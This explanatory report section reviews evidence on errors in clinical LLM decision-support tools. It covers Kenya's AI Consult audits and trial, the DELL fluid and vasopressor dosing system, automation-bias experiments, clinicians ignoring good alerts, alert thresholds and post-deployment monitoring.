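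The measured rate of fabrication in a deployed model depends heavily on what reviewers count. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 responses from the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians activated by pressing a button in 2024. The doctors found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%).

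Fourteen of the 50 cases involved drug names or abbreviations. In one, a clinician had written "FGC", meaning fair general condition, and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". In eight cases, the response contradicted the notes, for instance by stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician hadn't recorded anything about hydration. In another eight, the model misread a measurement. For example, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers didn't explain the other 20 clearly enough to classify.

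Several of these errors differ from the invented birthdays and court cases in earlier sections. In one, the model applied a correct sea-level standard for normal oxygen levels to a city at higher altitude. More knowledge of rare facts would not help with this error or with "FGC", though a list of Penda's abbreviations in the prompt would probably help with the second.

The same reviewers judged that 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs, in 54 responses, and the omission of an important possible diagnosis, in 37. By the reviewers' count, at least 65 of the 115 responses contained no hallucination, so a hospital that monitored only for invented content would miss most of the potentially harmful advice. Much of this advice would presumably count as hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition, which would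 more than double the hallucination rate.

### False details in the record

A model can also build on an error in its input. Omar and colleagues (2025) planted a false detail in patient cases to test whether models would elaborate on it instead of questioning it, and concluded that the models were highly vulnerable. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies this test as unlike real use because the false information was added deliberately.

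That fairly limits what a hospital can infer about its error rate from the experiment. The weakness still matters, because false details get into medical records without anyone planting them. If a clinician had copied the "female genital circumcision" error into her notes, the next model to read the record would have found a confident statement about a procedure that never took place. ClashEval found that models also tended to accept false doses in documents. A medical record is harder to check than a drug label, because the patient's memory is often the only other source of the facts.

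AI Consult is particularly exposed to this problem because it reviews notes and has no information about the patient beyond what the clinician typed. In three of the 12 safety reports, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the clinician never entered the relevant details or the patient left early.

### DELL: combining a model with rules from patient data

Intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. No label specifies how much a particular patient should get over the next four hours. A language model may have learned in pre-training that a patient who has already received a lot of fluid should get less, but not how much less.

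Mo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DELL*, found that models asked for such doses kept giving a few familiar numbers, such as 0 or 500 mL. Their system supplies numerical rules learned from earlier patients:

1. Six simple models learn from hospital records to predict doses. Most are decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements.
2. For a new patient, each simple model gives a predicted dose or range, together with the rule that produced it. The system translates both into ordinary language.
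3. The language model receives the patient's details and all the rules. It has to sort the advice into points of agreement, minor contradictions and major ones.
4. It adopts what the sources agree on, looks for a compromise on minor contradictions, and uses its general medical knowledge to settle major ones. It may also propose a dose that none of the sources suggested.

In one example, a patient had a surplus of more than five litres of fluid. Without the rules, the language model output 0 mL on the grounds that caution was needed. Under one rule, patients on a ventilator who had a surplus above 1,578 mL and had passed less than 2,048 mL received 775 mL. With that rule, the model output 775 mL, which matched the record.

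Mo and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They divided each of the two treatments into five dose ranges, which gives 25 combinations. The table shows results with DeepSeek-R1, the largest language model they used. The fluid error is a root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Method | Fluid error | Both doses in the right range |
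|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 879 mL | 9% |
| With retrieved treatment guidelines | 764 mL | 11% |
| With retrieved rules from the simple models | 732 mL | 15% |
| Vote of the simple models, no language model | 665 mL | 18% |
| DELL | 627 mL | 26% |

Guidelines helped little, probably because they don't contain numbers this specific. Most of the improvement in the fluid dose came from the simple models, whose vote alone did better than the language model with any of the other methods. The language model's contribution is clearer in the last column, where combining the rules raised the share of correct pairs from 18% to 26%.

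That contribution depends on a capable model and enough sources of rules. With the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, DELL's fluid error was 1,539 mL, more than twice that of the vote, so the language model was making the advice worse. With three or fewer sources, even the largest model did worse than the vote on every measure except the size of the fluid error. The small model alone had an average error of more than 60 litres, which means it sometimes proposed impossible amounts. A simple dose limit would catch those amounts but would miss a plausible error of half a litre.

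The main weakness of the test is that a dose counts as right if it matches what doctors gave, whether or not it was the best treatment. A system could score perfectly by reproducing their mistakes. Even by this standard, DELL chose the wrong combination three times out of four, which is too often for it to be trusted to set a dose. Its rules are still useful because a doctor can see that a suggestion is based on ventilated patients with a certain fluid balance and reject it if her patient is different.

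### When clinicians follow wrong advice

All these designs rely on a person to reject bad suggestions. People do this less reliably than designers might hope because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

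| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used a simulated system, not a language model, and the system was wrong 30% of the time. Few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate. But a lower error rate might make automation bias worse, since people have less reason to stay alert when a tool is nearly always right.

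*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to check. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in a wrong recommendation. This is a particular concern with language models because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation.

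AI Consult should reduce this risk because the clinician records her own view before she sees the model's advice, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 2024 consultations and concluded that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than beneficial advice. Clinicians had adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), but had acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

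The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because an audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but usually has to change her plan to adopt good advice. The main danger in these cases is false reassurance. The tool also did more good than harm in absolute terms, since clinicians reduced a risk in their own notes in 118 cases and follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

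The later version gave bad advice less often, at least in its most serious alerts. The panel in the 2025 trial rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier version's, which covers long written consultations rather than only red alerts.

Other trials in realistic settings have found weaker signs of automation bias than the experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. An algorithm then did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who hadn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text.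 It may equally mean that the help made little difference to doctors' decisions, and the trial didn't deliberately give anyone wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* does report a sign of overreliance. This randomised study tested an assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient, before she has formed her own view.

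### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians at Penda more often made the opposite mistake of not following good advice. In 362 of the 1,469 consultations from 2024, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model, more than five times the number of consultations in which they adopted harmful advice. In the 2025 trial, the panel considered the clinician's response to a red alert unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases. Since most of the alerts were sound and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them, most of these cases presumably involved good advice that the clinician did not follow or followed only in part.

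Diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States, according to an estimate in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. A tool that gives no output whenever it is uncertain would never cause a hallucination-related injury, but it would leave most of those errors uncorrected. If it instead reports every uncertainty, people stop reading its warnings. This alert fatigue can make a tool with many correct warnings less useful than one with a few.

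Penda's colours show how hard it is to choose the level. The table groups visits by the last colour the model assigned and gives the share in which the raters found an error. It includes visits where the software ran silently.

| Last colour | Error in tests | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

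The colours are informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Even when the tick for treatment was green, the raters found an error about one time in three. Judging from the published margins of error, roughly three-fifths of visits ended on yellow for treatment and a fifth on red. If so, nearly two-thirds of the treatment errors were in yellow visits, where the tool shows the clinician only a bell that she can ignore.

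Turning the bell into a compulsory window would show her those errors, but it would also leave an unresolved window in about four visits out of five. Nearly half of the yellow windows would concern treatments that the raters accepted. The underlying problem, as with models that decline to answer, is weak discrimination. By the same rough calculation, the colours separate visits with treatment errors from those without at an AUROC of about 0.6, although the raters' disagreements make the tool look worse than it is. Moving the threshold only trades missed errors for interruptions. Penda kept red for serious problems and worked hard to make clinicians respond to it.

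Irrelevant advice also makes people less willing to act on relevant advice. When the first version recommended drugs that Penda's clinics didn't stock, clinicians lost confidence in it, and Agweyu and colleagues suspect this is one reason they ignored so many good suggestions. A clinic can fix much of this by putting local guidelines and stock in the prompt, which is easier than improving the model's medical knowledge. More relevant advice won't necessarily keep clinicians using the tool, though. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in a hospital emergency department, found that the tool was safe but that doctors used it less and less over four weeks.

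Doctors may also ignore a model because they trust their own judgement more. In an earlier randomised study that the copilot researchers cite, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did well on the same kind of task. A warning therefore has to be correct and also persuade a doctor who has already made up her mind, though the same persuasiveness would make a wrong warning more dangerous.

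### Who checks the tools

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The 2025 trial had other safeguards. An ethics committee approved it, the researchers had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours, and an independent board could recommend stopping it. These safeguards normally end with the trial, but clinicians may keep using the tool for years.

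Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* notes that language models are rapidly entering clinical work, although the US Food and Drug Administration has approved none of them for clinical decision support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified American medical professionals, so doctors don't have to wait for a hospital to buy one. Penda's results are weak evidence about such a product, because a chatbot answers only when a doctor asks and has no red, yellow and green levels that a clinic has tuned to its own patients.

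In the same review of the 2024 consultations, Agweyu and colleagues argue that monitoring after deployment should be standard, as it is for new drugs, but doubt that companies and clinics will do it unless a regulator requires it. Developers often update their models, so a threshold that suited one version may be wrong for the next. Monitoring also has to cover more than invented content. Penda could see each alert, the clinician's response and the final notes, so it discovered that clinicians were ignoring good warnings.

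Courts can hold a lawyer responsible for a false citation because anyone can look the case up. A wrong dose in a patient's notes is harder to trace. The patient may recover anyway, or get worse for some other reason, and there is rarely an opponent with a motive to check the record. A clinic may never learn how often the model's advice was wrong unless it keeps the output and has doctors review a sample, as Penda did.
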